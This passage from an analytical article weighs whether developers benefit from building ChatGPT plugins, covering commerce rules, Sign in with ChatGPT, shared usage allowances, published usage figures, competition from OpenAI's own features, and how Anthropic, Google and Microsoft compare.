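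DevDay didn't change any of this. The commerce rules in OpenAI's August documentation are the same as those in its October guidelines. In November, OpenAI wrote that it was "actively working to support a wider range of commerce use cases", but it didn't give a date or mention digital subscriptions.

### Other ways to earn money

According to 張, TechCrunch noted that OpenAI hadn't announced any billing or revenue-sharing system comparable to an app store's. Developers can't count on income from use alone, as with the GPT Store, where payments to builders never expanded beyond a small test.

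A company with a paid product can still benefit indirectly. If the language school's subscribers practise more often because they can do it in ChatGPT, fewer may cancel. New learners may also try the plugin and later subscribe on the school's website. The school pays to run its own server, but the user's ChatGPT plan covers the use of the model.

Plugins can't show ads, so developers can't earn money from advertising. OpenAI does sell ads in ChatGPT, so a developer could pay to advertise to the same users there. The marketing service HubSpot can ask for access to a customer's ChatGPT Ads account.

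Large software companies can also sell through Marketplace, a catalogue for business customers that OpenAI introduced at DevDay and that is separate from the Plugin Directory. According to Shipper, eligible companies can buy approved software there with part of the money they have already committed to spend with OpenAI. A customer with money left in its contract might therefore buy a product it would otherwise have put off until the next budget. More than 30 partners joined at launch, including Adobe, Figma and Salesforce. Marketplace resembles a software store, but an independent developer, such as a student, can't simply list a plugin there.

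### Sign in with ChatGPT

When a user connects Slack to ChatGPT, she gives ChatGPT access to her Slack account. Sign in with ChatGPT instead lets her use her ChatGPT account to identify herself to another company, just as many websites let people sign in with Google.

The database service Supabase announced sign-in with ChatGPT on 29 July 2026. Firerun's *Supabase Now Lets You Sign In With ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Supabase immediately creates an account for a new user. If someone already has an account with the same email address, Supabase adds ChatGPT as another way to sign in. The option works on Supabase's website and in its ChatGPT plugin.

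OpenAI named six partners on 2 August: Airtable, GitLab, HubSpot, Notion, Supabase and Vercel. Other developers have to fill in a form to express interest.

At DevDay, OpenAI added a separate permission that lets a user allow another company's product to use some of the AI usage included in her ChatGPT plan. For example, the developer of a note-taking app that summarises documents would normally pay for the AI model. With the user's permission, the summaries count against her ChatGPT allowance instead.

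| | Sign in with ChatGPT | Sharing an allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | People signed in to ChatGPT, unless their organisation blocks it | Eligible Plus and Pro users |
| What the user gains | She doesn't need another password | She can use AI in another product without paying for the same usage twice |
| What the developer gains | Her name, email address and any profile picture | AI usage that the developer doesn't have to buy, up to the user's limit |
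| What stays private | Her chats, memory, files and billing details | Her chats and memory |

According to OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*, signing in to another company's app doesn't share a user's usage allowance by default. OpenAI has separate controls for any extra credits she has bought. Connecting an app doesn't give her more usage, and the other company can still charge for its own product.

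Shipper counted about 15 partners for shared allowances at launch, and 張 cites a report of 16, including Notion and the coding agent Devin. These products run outside ChatGPT, so a developer can benefit from shared allowances without building a plugin.

Manifest, a software vendor, estimates in *ChatGPT Plus* that a $20 subscription buys AI usage that would cost $100 to $200 at OpenAI's usual prices for developers, but warns that the deal might not last. The makers of the code editor Zed thanked OpenAI for continuing to support subscriptions in outside tools while other companies moved towards charging by use.

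OpenAI also controls the size of the allowance. Constantin (2026), in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’: OpenAI’s DevDay adds a $500 plan*, reported that OpenAI would halve the usage in its $200 plan from 30 October. OpenAI cancelled the cut the day before it was due to take effect. A partner whose customers relied on that plan would have spent a month expecting their allowance to be halved.

Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*, reports that Plus, Pro and Business subscribers would also get a single allowance in December for ordinary chats, ChatGPT Work and Codex. Chats in the quick Instant mode would not count towards it. If outside apps draw on the same allowance, someone who uses most of it in Devin could have little left for their own questions. Users can reduce that risk by setting a low limit for each app.

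### What is known about use

OpenAI has published large figures for its audience but very few for plugins:

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users | More than 1.2 billion | OpenAI |
| Weekly users of ChatGPT Work and Codex | More than 35 million | OpenAI, as 張 reports |
| Businesses that use OpenAI's products | 2.5 million | OpenAI, as 張 reports |
| Apps that OpenAI's dots can reach | More than 4,000 | News reports of DevDay |
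| Traffic from two outside coding tools, Pi and OpenCode | About 5% each | An OpenAI executive, as Manifest reports |
| Plugin installations | Not published | |
| People who still use a plugin after a month | Not published | |
| Developers' income from plugins | Not published | |

Work and Codex have 35 million users, equal to about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly total. Plugins can reach more people than that because they also work in ordinary chats. But event-triggered tasks run in Work, so a developer who builds mainly for those should plan for the smaller audience.

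The two 5% figures are evidence that people use their ChatGPT accounts in other companies' products. But they don't apply to plugins, because Pi and OpenCode are separate programs.

OpenAI must have data on how long people keep using plugins, because it has used that data in its rankings since August. It could publish the figures for typical plugins without identifying any developer. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether people return to plugins or try them only once.

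Even a count of installations could overstate demand for a plugin. OpenAI has offered $50 in credits to eligible workspaces that activate the plugin for Stripe, a payments company, according to OpenAI's *Stripe plugin for ChatGPT*. Some customers may have installed it mainly for the credits.

Hands-on reports are mixed. Shipper tested dots, which use plugins to work in other services, for several days before DevDay. He came to use his dot more than any other part of ChatGPT, but he had so many problems with permissions and lost messages that he advised most people to wait a week or two. He found Space, OpenAI's own area for documents, more reliable. The tldraw and Adobe extensions show that a useful product is possible, but neither company has published figures on its extension's usage or effect on sales.

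### The case against building a plugin

A developer can make a good plugin and still get few users, because its visibility depends on what OpenAI features and what ChatGPT suggests. If either changes, she may lose most of her new customers through no fault of her own, and she can't make up for it by buying ads inside other developers' plugins.

OpenAI competes with some of these developers too. Its Meetings plugin takes notes, which is the main business of several startups, and its Data and Code Review plugins could compete with other companies' products. OpenAI can build such features deeply into ChatGPT and promote them in its own directory.

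Notion is in an especially awkward position. It has a ChatGPT plugin, accepts Sign in with ChatGPT and lets customers use their ChatGPT allowance. Yet Shipper describes Space as OpenAI's intended replacement for tools such as Notion, Google Docs and Microsoft Word. Customers who find it convenient to read their Notion pages in ChatGPT are also more likely to start keeping them in Space.

OpenAI's rules could make this worse. Plugins must offer something new even after publication, so a plugin might no longer meet this requirement if OpenAI adds its main feature to ChatGPT. OpenAI hasn't said whether it would remove a plugin for this reason.

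The developer may also lose touch with customers. When ChatGPT answers a question with the language school's material, the learner may credit ChatGPT and forget the school. She may never visit the school's website, where she would have seen its other courses. Because the plugin can't promote an upgrade, the school has fewer chances to turn her into a paying customer.

These objections have reasonable replies. Most plugins that hold personal data require an account, so the company usually knows who its users are and can contact them under its own privacy policy. A sidebar view also makes the company's name and design more visible than a text answer does. Staying out of ChatGPT wouldn't stop OpenAI from making a meeting-notes tool.

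Building a plugin may still be useful if it attracts few customers through ChatGPT, because the same MCP server can work with other AI products. For a company like Adobe, which already has paying customers, a plugin is a modest addition to the business.

A startup that planned to sell only a ChatGPT plugin would take a much greater risk. It couldn't charge for the plugin in ChatGPT, and it would depend on a possible competitor for new users. A safer plan would be to build a product that people can buy and use elsewhere, and treat ChatGPT as one way to find customers.

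### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Developers can reuse much of what they build for ChatGPT in Anthropic's Claude products, which also use MCP, plugins and skills. But Anthropic is stricter than OpenAI about subscriptions. Manifest reports that Anthropic has restricted them to its own apps, so developers can't rely on Claude subscriptions to cover their AI costs.

Google gives outside developers less freedom with event triggers because it chooses which apps can start an agent in Gemini Enterprise. Its planned switch from Gems to skills should at least help developers reuse their instructions.

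Microsoft's advantage is that many people already spend their working day in Word and Excel. Its marketplace offers add-ins that work beside an open document. OpenAI uses that marketplace itself. Since 17 September, people have been able to install ChatGPT in Word through the same Microsoft add-in they use for Excel and PowerPoint.
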